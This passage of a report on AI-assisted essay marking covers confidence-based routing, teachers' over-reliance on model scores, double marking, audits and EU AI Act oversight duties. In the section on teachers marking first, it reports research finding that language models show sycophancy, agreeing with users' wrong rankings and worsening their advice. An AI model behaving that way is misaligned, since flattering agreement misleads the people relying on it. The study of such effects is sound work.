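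The evidence for a marking rule based on confidence scores is thin because it comes from one small study. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 essays fell below the threshold. The markers also read every essay, so the experiment did not test what happens when teachers only skim the high-confidence ones. The study offers some support for sending low-confidence essays to experienced teachers, but none for paying less attention to the rest.

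### A thousand essays

The invented essays from the calibration check show what routing can achieve. Suppose a school sends every essay with a confidence score below 0.9 to a teacher and accepts the model's marks on the rest after a quick look. A mark counts as seriously wrong if it is three or more points from the reference score.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
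| Essays | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Seriously wrong marks | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Wrong marks that teachers correct | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong marks left | 35 | 36 | 71 |

Closely reading the 300 routed essays reduces the number of seriously wrong marks from 125 to 71. If teachers instead read 300 essays chosen at random and corrected the same 60 per cent of the errors they came across, they would find about 38 wrong marks and correct about 23, leaving 102. Reading all 1,000 essays would leave 50. Routing therefore corrects 72 per cent as many wrong marks as reading every essay would, while teachers read only 30 per cent of the essays.

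Of the 71 errors left, 35 are in essays that nobody read closely, so better reading of the low-confidence essays could remove at most the other 36. The school could raise the threshold so that teachers also read the next 300 essays, which have an average confidence of 0.93. These contain 23 of the 35 errors, and at the same rate as before, teachers would correct about 14 of them. The same amount of work on the first 300 essays produced 54 corrections, about four times as many.

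### Wrong marks with high confidence

Confident errors are hard to catch because the misjudgement that makes a mark wrong can also make the confidence score high. If a model has learned that good essays state their position in the opening paragraph, it may give a low mark and a high confidence score to an essay that builds up to its position at the end. Running the model again would probably produce the same low mark, with a justification worded just as confidently.

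*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) reports this problem in a system for marking maths answers. Two runs of the model mark each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The third run can miss an error when the first two share a mistaken premise. The paper also cites earlier work in which 22 per cent of wrong scores had high confidence, close to the 28 per cent (35 of 125) in the invented case.

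Confident errors can also be concentrated in one group of pupils. Suppose 50 of the 700 high-confidence essays are by pupils who argue through a story, and the model gives 25 of them a seriously wrong mark. The other 650 essays contain the remaining 10 errors. Half of the pupils who argue through a story then have a wrong mark, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the others, yet 95 per cent of all 700 marks are still right. The same could happen to pupils with a particular first language. A calibration table would reveal the problem only if the school knew which groups to check and made a separate table for each.

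### What teachers do with a confidence label

The experienced teachers in Xiao and colleagues' experiment rated the helpfulness of confidence scores 4.8 out of 5, higher than the explanations (4.7) or the predicted marks (4.6), and said the scores alerted them to difficult essays. However, it is unknown how confidence scores alone affect the marking.

Uma and colleagues tested a simpler display with 14 primary school teachers in Singapore, who marked short maths answers worth 1 to 4 marks. Teachers could mark each answer without help or open the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The AI's mark came with a label of high or low confidence and an explanation, which was either a step-by-step account with the rubric or a short summary. The last two columns cover only the answers for which a teacher opened the AI's mark.

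| Explanation | Confidence label | AI marks accepted, of all answers | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 84% | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 48% | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 73% | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 69% | 36% |

Teachers clearly noticed the confidence label, since they accepted far fewer marks when it was low. But among the marks they opened, they changed wrong marks only 5 points more often when the label was low, and right marks 9 or 23 points more often. The label seems to have made teachers more willing to change marks in general without helping them tell which were wrong. When wrong marks came with a high-confidence label and a step-by-step explanation, teachers left 43 per cent of them unchanged.

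In interviews, the teachers said they judged how hard an answer would be to mark before looking at the AI's confidence label. If the answer looked easy, they accepted the AI's mark when confidence was high and marked the answer themselves when it was low. If the pupil's working differed from the model solution, they preferred to mark it themselves whatever the label. One teacher took low confidence to mean that the AI had made a mistake, and another asked, "If your AI isn’t 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?"

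The study was small, and its conditions differed from ordinary marking. The researchers balanced the answers by confidence and by whether the AI was right, so wrong marks were much more common than the system's usual 2 to 16 per cent. If wrong marks were equally common under both labels, the labels gave teachers no useful information, and a real system's labels might help more. No group worked without labels, so the effect of having a label is unknown. The teachers and two of the three authors worked for the education company that funded the research.

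### Random samples and grade boundaries

Random sampling corrects fewer errors than routing for the same amount of reading, but it also covers high-confidence errors. If a teacher at the invented school also read 70 of the 700 high-confidence essays, chosen at random, the sample would include about 3.5 seriously wrong marks. Correcting them would hardly change the total, but the sample would reveal a serious failure, because an error rate of 20 per cent would produce about 14 such marks. The sample is too small to distinguish between error rates of 5 and 8 per cent, and it would contain only about five essays by the storytellers.

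Texas combines several ways of choosing responses for human scoring in its state tests, where the large number of responses makes random samples much more informative. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million short answers and essays in reading and language arts. An automated engine scored them all first. People then scored about 28 per cent of them without seeing the engine's scores, and the human scores became final. The responses they scored included a random tenth of the total, the tenth with the lowest confidence scores, and those the engine flagged as unusual. The engine did poorly on the low-confidence responses, which suggests that the confidence scores helped to find difficult ones.

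The flag for unusual responses matters because an odd essay can get a confident score. The random sample also let the Texas Education Agency compare the engine with human scorers for each group of pupils. Essays of fewer than nine words still get an automatic zero without human scoring. The agency says it also uses the human scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period.

Another method is to read essays whose proposed mark is close to a grade boundary, where a small error can change the result. If the remaining probability of 0.1 in the phone essay example is split equally between 10 and 14, the chance that the essay deserves to fail is 0.2 + 0.05, or 25 per cent, with a pass mark of 12, and close to zero with a pass mark of 10. The confidence score is 0.4 in both cases, so routing by confidence would treat them alike, although an error matters much more when the pass mark is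 12.

Boundary review makes most sense for exams that pupils pass or fail, and less for classwork, where every mark counts as feedback. It also misses large errors. When GPT-4o gave a 3 to essays that human markers had given a 5, a check of the scores next to the top grade would not have found them. A school also has to check both sides of the boundary, because teachers who reread only the narrow fails will not find pupils who passed by mistake.

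Requests for rescoring are similarly one-sided, because schools and families have little reason to question a generous mark. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the tests the Dallas school district sent back received higher scores after human rescoring. The district's argument from this figure did not persuade a judge, who wrote that rescoring can show whether the automated system and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. To estimate how often the engine marks too low, the district would need at least two people to score each response in a random sample of its tests without seeing the engine's score.

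## Review procedures and safeguards that have been tried

Routing determines which essays a teacher reads closely, and a separate design choice determines what the teacher sees on opening one. For the phone essay, the system could show the model's mark of 12 immediately or withhold it until the teacher has entered a mark. It could also show only the passages relevant to the rubric, or keep the model's mark and the teacher's entirely separate.

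### What the teacher sees first

Each of these choices trades the teacher's time against the independence of the teacher's mark. The following figures are invented to give a rough comparison for 600 essays a year. Marking an essay carefully takes 8 minutes, or 6 if the system highlights the relevant passages. A quick look at a proposed score and its reasons takes 2 minutes. Reading only the reasons takes half a minute, and so does comparing two finished marks. For one essay in five, the two marks differ enough to need another look, which takes 4 minutes.

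| Procedure | Hours a year | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 80 | The mark from any influence by the model |
| Model's score first, quick look | 20 | Pupils from obvious mistakes only |
| Model's score first, careful marking | 85 | The reading, but not the mark from anchoring |
| Highlighted evidence, no score | 60 | The mark from a number, but not from gaps in the highlighting |
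| Teacher first, model's score afterwards | 93 | The teacher's first mark |
| Teacher and model separately, large gaps checked | 88 | Both marks, until a large gap brings them together |
| Two teachers separately, large gaps checked | 168 | Both marks, and the result from the model's errors |

Teachers save a lot of time only when they see the model's score first and then take a quick look at the essay. They save those 60 hours by reading less, which makes them less likely to notice that the 12 should be a 15. A teacher who sees the 12 and still marks the essay carefully spends slightly more time than one who has no model, and may still be anchored to the model's score.

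If the teacher marks first, as the markers in the Beijing co-grading experiment did, the model's score cannot affect the first mark. The school also gets a record of what the teacher thought before seeing the model's score, so it can calculate the weight of advice and check whether teachers' changes improve the marks. The model's score can still affect the final mark, since a teacher who gave a 16 may move to 14 after seeing the model's 12. Marking first also works only if the teacher judges the essay before entering a mark, and a tired teacher can type any number to make the model's score appear.

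*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists delaying the AI's advice and making people decide first among the remedies studied for over-reliance. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned teachers to score essays before or after seeing the model's score, so it is unknown how many wrong scores would be prevented by having teachers score first.

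When the teacher marks first, the model should not see the teacher's mark. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which people gave a model their own rankings. The users' errors carried over into the model's advice, and both the advice and the users' final answers got worse. Training the users reduced direct copying of their wrong rankings but did not stop their errors from spreading. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether it agrees with a mark of 16 may learn little if it agrees. A marking system can avoid this problem by storing the model's score before the teacher enters one.

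In *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), five teaching assistants at an American university marked economics essays as usual. Over 20 one-hour sessions, they then looked at GPT-4o's comments on essays they had already marked. Two realised they had overlooked rubric criteria that the model had picked up. Almost all said that if they had the comments while marking, they would still read and judge the essay themselves before looking at the model's judgement. The comments can therefore be useful even after marking, although these were the assistants' impressions and nobody measured whether their marks improved.

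The same sessions also give some indication of how showing evidence without a score might work. GPT-4o's comments came with highlighting of the sentences it had used. One assistant expected this to be faster than reading an essay carefully twice, but worried about overlooking sentences that were not highlighted. On the phone essay, highlighting could lead the teacher to notice the bus that broke down and miss the classmate with diabetes. Removing the score of 12 would remove the anchor, but the teacher could still arrive at 12 by reading only the passages that support it. The assistants also saw the model's verdict on each criterion, so the sessions did not test evidence alone.

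Hiding who proposed a score is a smaller change. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers assessing students' journey maps, a type of diagram used in design courses, chose between three unlabelled scores. One came from an AI, one from teaching assistants, and one combined the two. Hiding the source would remove the extra deference to AI that the Greek experiment found for harsh marks, but the scores themselves would still influence teachers, and that was probably the larger effect.

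### Double marking with a model as the second marker

In independent double marking, two markers score the same essay without seeing each other's marks, and someone reviews the essay if the marks are far apart. In the Classical Greek exam study, second examiners who could see the first mark never differed from it by enough to trigger a third opinion. Having two teachers mark each essay doubles the marking time, so schools may be tempted to use a model as one of the markers.

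This arrangement needs a rule for how large a gap between scores must be to trigger a review, and the rule can fail if the model is generous or harsh overall. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared an AI's marks with official examiners' marks. The total scores were strongly related, but in the first of two rounds the AI gave more points on average in all four comparisons.

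Suppose a model marks every essay two points too high, as Model C did, and the school checks any essay where the teacher's and model's marks differ by three points or more. The school will then check a teacher's mark that is one point too low but miss one that is four points too high. It should first correct the model's average error, using marks from teachers who have not seen the model's scores.

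A model's marks can also rarely differ much from human marks even if the model can't tell good essays from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) includes a test on essays in which human marks averaged 66.3 (standard deviation 6.1). The AI's marks averaged 52.4 (standard deviation 11.0) when it had only the essays, and 64.0 (standard deviation 4.3) when it also had a marking scheme and five sample essays from across the range of human marks. According to the paper, the closer match may come from learning what marks usually look like, and the human markers agreed poorly with one another.

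These figures show how misleading a gap rule can be. Suppose that the human and AI marks were unrelated and both followed a bell curve. A rule that checks gaps of more than 10 points would flag about 65 per cent of essays when the AI had no samples, but only about 20 per cent when it had them. The AI's marks in this example would be no better than random draws from a narrower range, but a school might take the drop as proof that the model had become a good second marker.

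When the two marks differ widely, the system could ask the teacher to look again without showing the model's mark, or pass the essay to a colleague who has seen neither mark. A teacher who gave a 16 would then reconsider it without knowing whether the model had proposed 12 or 20.

### Reasons, sources and a tick for every criterion

*The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, takes the more common approach of showing the AI's score alongside other information. Their prototype, from the Belgian university KU Leuven, is for short essays in which first-year education students argue for and against a statement about teaching. GPT-4o scores each rubric criterion separately, and the screen shows each score with a written reason and, where relevant, numbered references to course materials that the teacher can open.

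A graph beside each score shows the model's certainty, and the teacher can open a longer explanation with suggestions about where human judgement matters most. A quality report shows how well the AI's scores matched human scores in earlier years. The teacher must then accept or edit the score for every criterion. Specialists in human-computer interaction had asked for this step at an earlier design session.

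Having to confirm each criterion makes it harder to skip one by accident, but ticking a box takes a second whether or not the teacher has read the essay. With five criteria and 27 essays, a teacher would tick 135 boxes. The quality report may be more useful because it can show that the model is weak on one criterion even when it does well overall. It requires scores from human markers who have not seen the AI's scores.

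Seven teaching assistants in educational sciences tried the prototype. It was not fully working, but a model had produced the scores and justifications they saw. Four worried about the workload because the justifications were short individually but long together. One said the tool would not save time because of the extra reading, and the group agreed that they would not use a tool slower than marking by hand.

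Three thought that AI could save time on form. One said of referencing style and language, "You can almost blindly accept it." They kept this view even after learning that the quality report showed less agreement with human markers on language than on content. They may have assumed that anything with fixed rules is easy for a computer. Earlier tests of GPT-4o and other models do not generally support that assumption, and Llama 3.1 was least accurate on grammar in one collection of essays.

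These opinions come from one session with a prototype and do not measure reliance. The assistant who would almost blindly accept style marks might check them when a real student's grade is at stake. To find out, the researchers would have to include some wrong style marks and count how many the assistants accepted. They next plan to run a think-aloud and interview study with the people who teach the course.

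Another assistant wanted the order reversed, with "the teacher first". Keulemans and colleagues now propose a version that lets teachers hide the AI's score, which otherwise appears next to their own. Teachers who are already careful may be the ones who use this option. In the chatbot experiment with links to sources, most participants never opened one.

The assistants were also more open to AI in work that does not count towards a grade. Students in a science class in Tian and colleagues' pilot similarly thought the grading tool would be great for checking their work before submission. The student would then see the model's score, and the teacher could mark the final version without seeing it.

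### Leaving the comment and score blank

Lu and colleagues went further with FeedbackWriter, the system in the American economics trial, by leaving the final comments and scores blank, so that students received only what an assistant had entered. For each of about 35 rubric items, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The assistant can insert the draft, insert a stock comment from the instructors, edit either one or write a new comment.

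The empty boxes make the AI's wording optional, but its verdict is already on the screen as a coloured checkbox. The assistants must click to change a verdict from "met" to "missing", but can accept it without doing anything. The design therefore discourages copying a comment more than it discourages accepting a verdict, although the verdicts matter more for the score because the assistants used them to assign points.

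On the 703 essays they marked with AI help, the assistants made 6,121 comments. They inserted an AI draft for about 51 per cent of these and a stock comment for about 22 per cent. They edited 806 of the inserted comments, or about 18 per cent, often to add a hint or point to a particular passage. They kept 88.7 per cent of the model's verdicts and changed the rest.

Lu and colleagues treat the changes as a sign that the assistants did not accept suggestions blindly. The changes support that conclusion, but the share of changed verdicts does not show how many wrong ones the assistants missed. A separate check allows a rough estimate. An expert spent more than 13 hours judging all the rubric items for 60 essays, and GPT-4o, using the same method as in FeedbackWriter, agreed with the expert on 84.6 per cent of the items.

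If the expert's standard is right and the model was equally accurate on the 703 essays, about 15.4 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. The assistants changed only 11.3 per cent. Even if every change corrected an error, they missed about 27 per cent of the model's errors, or 4.1 per cent of all verdicts.

The paper also reports an average of 2.83 changed verdicts per essay, which is only about 8 per cent of the verdicts. At that rate, the assistants would have missed nearly half the errors.

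This estimate is weak because it relies on one expert, and some disagreements were probably borderline cases where the assistants' view was as defensible as the expert's. The assistants might also have made some of the same errors without the model. Still, the estimate suggests that trained markers with a carefully designed screen can leave many wrong verdicts in place. The assistants had earned top grades in the course, had spent a semester learning to give feedback and met every week to compare their marking.

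The assistants said they made their own judgements before checking the model's. They also noticed that it was easier to catch the model wrongly marking a requirement as missing than wrongly marking one as met, because they looked for missing requirements in the essay but had less reason to look for those marked as met. One assistant preferred a strict model because "if it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

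Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making the model stricter if it has to err in one direction. That makes sense for comments on a first draft, where an unnecessary suggestion does the student little harm. It is riskier for final marks, because the Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it, and the pupil loses points if the teacher misses an error.

### Better comments and accurate scores are different results

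Students' revised drafts improved by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which is about 5 percentage points on the rubric, or roughly two more requirements met. Lu and colleagues measured the improvement with GPT-4o, using the same rubric and method that had produced the suggestions. They used GPT-4o because the assistants' own scores varied too much from one assistant to another and a single person could not mark every essay.

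Using GPT-4o to judge the revisions may favour the AI-assisted group. If GPT-4o misreads a requirement, its comment can lead the student to satisfy the misreading, and GPT-4o will then count the revision as better. The expert's 84.6 per cent agreement makes it unlikely that this bias explains the whole gain, but the real effect could still be smaller than the measured one. Scores on a later test, which humans marked without knowing each student's group, averaged 59 per cent after AI-assisted comments and 56 per cent after ordinary ones. The difference was not significant, and after adjustment for other factors it was close to zero.

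Neither result shows whether the assistants scored essays more accurately with AI help. That would require comparing their scores with an expert's in both conditions. The assistants' scores varied less from one another when they used FeedbackWriter, but shared suggestions can produce agreement even when the suggestions are wrong. The assistants kept 88.7 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts, and Lu and colleagues also cite this as support for using the model as the scorer. But the assistants had seen those verdicts, which inflates the figure by an unknown amount.

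The assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI help as without it, although one of them described the work as "much quicker with the AI". They spent much of their effort checking the suggestions one by one. Their comments were longer with AI help, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. A school might still find the system worthwhile if it wants fuller comments rather than shorter marking hours.

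### Warning teachers that the model makes mistakes

An on-screen warning is the easiest safeguard to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants looked at images of tissue and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The task required no medical knowledge. A simulated AI suggested answers for 60 images and was wrong on all 10 images of one type. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

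The table gives the error rates for the type of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Told that 20% of suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | Told that 80% of suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
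| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments. People who read that 20 per cent of the suggestions were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted images. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages did not differ significantly in their effect. In the second experiment, the general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved the errors.

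The third experiment repeated the second, and the warning removed hardly any of the harm done by the AI's suggestions while the AI was on. Warned people made errors on 32 per cent of the critical images, compared with 35 per cent for unwarned people and 4 per cent for people who had never had the AI's help.

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning helped after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group then differed significantly from the unassisted group. This argument is indirect, and when they compared the warned and unwarned groups directly, the difference was not significant. The difference between 15 and 24 per cent in the table may reflect a real effect, but the experiment is too imprecise to establish it.

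In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of the people who had the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17. They still failed to reject many of its wrong suggestions, so a belief that the AI was perfect does not explain why they followed them. A teacher could likewise know that one score in five is wrong without knowing whether the phone essay's 12 is one of them.

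A warning about a specific weakness, such as that the system marks strong essays about two points too low, might be more useful to a teacher than a general one, because the teacher would know which scores to doubt and in which direction. Even a specific warning may have limited effect, though. In the Leuven session, the assistants heard that the AI agreed less with humans on language and still wanted to leave language to it.

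### Training

Training can explain more than a warning, but short training has had poor results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided final-year high school students into two groups. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

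The students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text also rejected correct advice more often. The text seems to have made them generally more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. Low confidence labels had a similar effect on the primary teachers in Singapore.

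*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found a better result, with an AI-literacy intervention improving how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their results does not show what makes training work. Both tested students, so neither shows how well training would work for teachers marking essays.

Teachers may learn more from using a particular system than from a general course on AI. After looking at the comments on two essays, one of the economics assistants noticed a pattern in the rubric items the model got wrong, and then relied mainly on personal judgement for those items. A school could encourage this kind of learning by having teachers mark 20 essays that already have independent scores, see the model's proposals and the errors in them, and discuss which errors they had accepted.

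Such practice would give teachers the feedback that ordinary marking lacks. In an earlier experiment, people learned from such feedback to rely less on a bad adviser. The school would have to repeat the practice after every major model update.

### Planted wrong scores

A school can measure over-reliance by planting wrong scores. For example, the system could show a 12 for an essay that several teachers have independently marked at 15, and the school could record whether the teacher reviewing it changes the score. The Greek experiment used wrong marks this way for research. As a routine safeguard, planted scores would show how well teachers catch errors and might keep them alert, because they would know that some scores were deliberately wrong.

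A few planted scores are not enough to measure one teacher's detection rate precisely. If a teacher catches three out of five, the estimated rate is 60 per cent, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 40 planted scores over a year, the standard error would fall to about 8 points. The results are more useful for assessing a whole department than for judging individual teachers.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A model can write a fluent justification for almost any score it receives, so the system should generate a justification for the false score rather than leave one that visibly doesn't match. If the real errors are mostly two points and always on strong essays, catching five-point errors on average essays would not show that a teacher can catch the real ones. Too many planted errors could also make teachers distrust correct scores and rely on the model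 too little.

When a teacher accepts a planted wrong score, a real pupil has the wrong mark until someone corrects it, so the system has to restore the independent score before returning the essay. Using old essays avoids this, but teachers may recognise them or notice that they don't come from their class. Planting scores also requires independent marking, which takes some of the hours the school hoped to save.

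### Making the teacher write a reason

A school could also require teachers to write a reason for the final mark. If they have to do this only when they change the model's score, accepting it becomes the easier choice. In the annotation experiment described earlier, people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

The requirement would be fairer if it applied to accepted scores too. A useful reason would mention something missing from the model's justification, such as a passage it did not quote. In the phone essay, a teacher looking for such a passage would probably find the lockers or the classmate with diabetes. If teachers only had to write something, "I agree with the comment" would be enough, even though it would not show that they had read the essay.

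Giving a reason for every mark would add 10 hours to a year of 600 essays, at a minute per essay. Teachers under pressure might copy the model's wording or ask another chatbot for a reason. A department could limit both the time and the temptation by requiring reasons for only a random tenth of the essays, chosen after the teacher has entered the mark.

### Auditing the final marks

An audit checks the marks after the teacher has finished. A colleague who has seen neither the model's score nor the teacher's final mark scores a random sample of essays again. The school then has three marks for each essay, and comparing their averages separates the model's error from the teacher's response to it:

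Share of the model's error left = (average final mark − average independent mark) / (average model score − average independent mark)

If the independent marks average 14, the model's scores 12 and the final marks 13, the share is (13 − 14)/(12 − 14) = 0.5, so the teachers have corrected half of the model's error. The formula does not work when the model's average error is close to zero, because errors in both directions cancel out. The school then has to compare the marks essay by essay, or separately for weak and strong essays.

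A sample of 50 essays is enough to find a large average error. If the differences between final and independent marks have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.35. An average error of one point would be detectable, but an error affecting only five of the 50 pupils probably would not. At 8 minutes an essay, the audit would take about 7 hours.

The system's records offer an easier way to check whether a teacher read an essay. FeedbackWriter logs the time of every action, and Lu and colleagues used these logs to estimate how long the assistants spent on each essay. At about 250 words a minute, reading the 500-word phone essay takes 2 minutes. A teacher who accepts the score of 12 after 20 seconds has not read the essay in that session. A longer time doesn't prove that the teacher read it, since they may have been answering an email.

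Pupils can catch errors too. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, describes marking with his own tool. A few times it deducted points for work it had failed to detect, usually because a screenshot was cut off or the writing was faint. The students complained and he gave the points back. He finds that students challenge the AI more readily than they challenge him, and he and an administrator agreed that a teacher should re-mark contested work by hand. Complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because students rarely complain about a mark that is too high.

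### Volume, fatigue and repeated use

All these safeguards add to the workload that led the school to use a model. Swanson built his tool after two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. He then added a feature that could return the AI's grade and comment to a student before he had seen either. He removed it in April 2026, after a student thanked him for an encouraging comment he had not written or read. He says that review must mean more than a glance and a click, and he now goes through every grade on a review screen.

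His account covers one teacher and mostly concerns designs, code and photographs rather than essays, but it shows how review can disappear without anyone deciding that it is unnecessary. Each step that saves a click seems reasonable when hundreds of assignments are waiting. A school that adopts collaborative scoring could prevent this by setting the review time in advance. If 27 essays need 8 minutes each, the teacher needs 3 hours and 36 minutes. A teacher given only one hour would have about 2 minutes per essay and could not read them as carefully.

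Tired markers also make mistakes without a model. The economics assistants described marking as fatiguing, and one accepted "alternatives" in place of a required term in one session but deducted points for it in another. A model's suggestion could draw attention to such slips, but it could also become harder to resist as the teacher gets tired. The studies of FeedbackWriter and the Leuven prototype did not vary workload or fatigue, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

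Reliance can grow within a single session. In Vicente and Matute's first and third experiments, people who received no warning followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often in the second half of the assisted images than in the first half. The AI made no errors on the first 10 images, so people may have learned to trust it before its errors began. In the third experiment, the warned group's errors also increased. The second experiment found no clear change.

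FeedbackWriter's records provide limited evidence about the effects of repeated use. The assistants changed about 4.7 verdicts per essay on the first drafts of the first assignment, but only 0.7 on those of the second. The groups had swapped between assignments, so different assistants were using the AI, and the drop isn't evidence of growing complacency. Lu and colleagues attribute it to a clearer rubric for the second assignment, which is plausible. When the same assistants marked both first and final drafts, they changed about as many verdicts on each.

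A model can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In the third tissue experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its mistake after it was turned off. They made it more often than people who had never used the AI, even though they had learned and practised the right rule. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

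A teacher who works with Scorer E for a year might come to see its harsh marks for strong essays as normal. The teacher's unaided marks would then also be too low, and the teacher would miss the error in an audit. However, the tissue task took about 13 minutes, and the errors had already begun to fall once the AI was off. The task cannot show whether experienced teachers adopt a model's biases over months or how long they would keep them.

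Teachers who rely on the model may also lose skill. Lu and colleagues cite decades of automation research in which people who mostly supervise a system lose track of the situation and struggle to take over when it fails. A teacher who takes over has to score an essay without a suggestion and know what separates a 12 from a 15. The risk is greater for trainees than for experienced teachers, because trainees may never have learned to mark without the model.

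Regularly marking some essays without the model is a sensible precaution because it keeps the teacher in practice and gives the school marks that no suggestion has directly influenced. If a teacher marks every tenth essay this way, 60 of the year's 600 essays take 8 minutes each, or 8 hours. To detect drift in the teacher's own standard, the school should compare some of these marks with those of a colleague who does not use the system.

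## What law and testing authorities require of human review

EU law and England's exam regulator both require human involvement, but neither explicitly requires schools to audit final marks or plant wrong scores to test whether teachers notice them. It is hard to say how much a teacher must do before a score counts as the teacher's own decision.

### When a marking system is high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the uses that count as high-risk. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes the entry that covers marking, which applies to systems meant for assessing what pupils have learned. It also applies if the results help to decide how a pupil's teaching continues.

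A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a teacher makes the final decision. The European Commission's examples include systems that analyse assignments counting towards a final evaluation and propose grades, which is a fair description of collaborative scoring. They also include a learning assistant whose progress reports inform a teacher's end-of-year grades. A tool for feedback on practice essays could therefore be high-risk if teachers also use its reports for grading.

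The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain examples of this kind. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision from its high-risk category. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that compares a teacher's finished marks with that teacher's usual pattern and flags inconsistencies. A system that only checks marks after the teacher has entered them might qualify, but one that shows the teacher a suggested score first almost certainly would not. Both judgments are interpretations of the Act. The exemption never covers systems that profile individual pupils.

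### What the developer and the school must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the school. These are the ones that matter most for human review:

| | Provider | School |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
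| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Follow the instructions and monitor the system (Article 26) |
| Records | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Pupils' rights | Manage foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Tell pupils about the system (Article 26) and, in a state school, assess its effect on their rights before first use (Article 27) |

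None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems in the annex now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the same date for both providers and deployers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Every article in the table is in those sections.

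The July amendment weakened a duty that already applies to schools. They previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this. A short text about the system's limits could plausibly count as such a measure, although a similar text did not reduce over-reliance among Puppart and Aru's students.

A school may also take on the developer's duties without intending to. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, summarises Article 25 as saying that an organisation becomes the provider of a general system if it repurposes that system for a use in the annex. A school could become a provider this way if it gives a general chatbot its own rubric and instructions and tells teachers to mark with it.

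### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the overseer, here the teacher grading the phone essay, can understand what the system does well and badly, interpret the score of 12 correctly, and disregard or override it. The teacher must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias and describes as a particular concern with systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

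Making teachers aware that the AI can be wrong may not be enough to stop them relying on it too much. In Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment, people estimated the AI's error rate about correctly and still followed many of its wrong suggestions. A developer who adds a warning and an override button has partly addressed Article 14, but has not shown that teachers override the scores that are wrong.

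The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such rule for essay marking, so it allows the check to be done by a single teacher who has already seen the model's score.

The Act also requires developers to state how accurate the system is, but not how accurately teachers score when they use it. A developer could correctly report a QWK of 0.80 for a system even if the teachers who use it correct hardly any of its errors.

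### When the score itself may be the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to marking. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires such a decision, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

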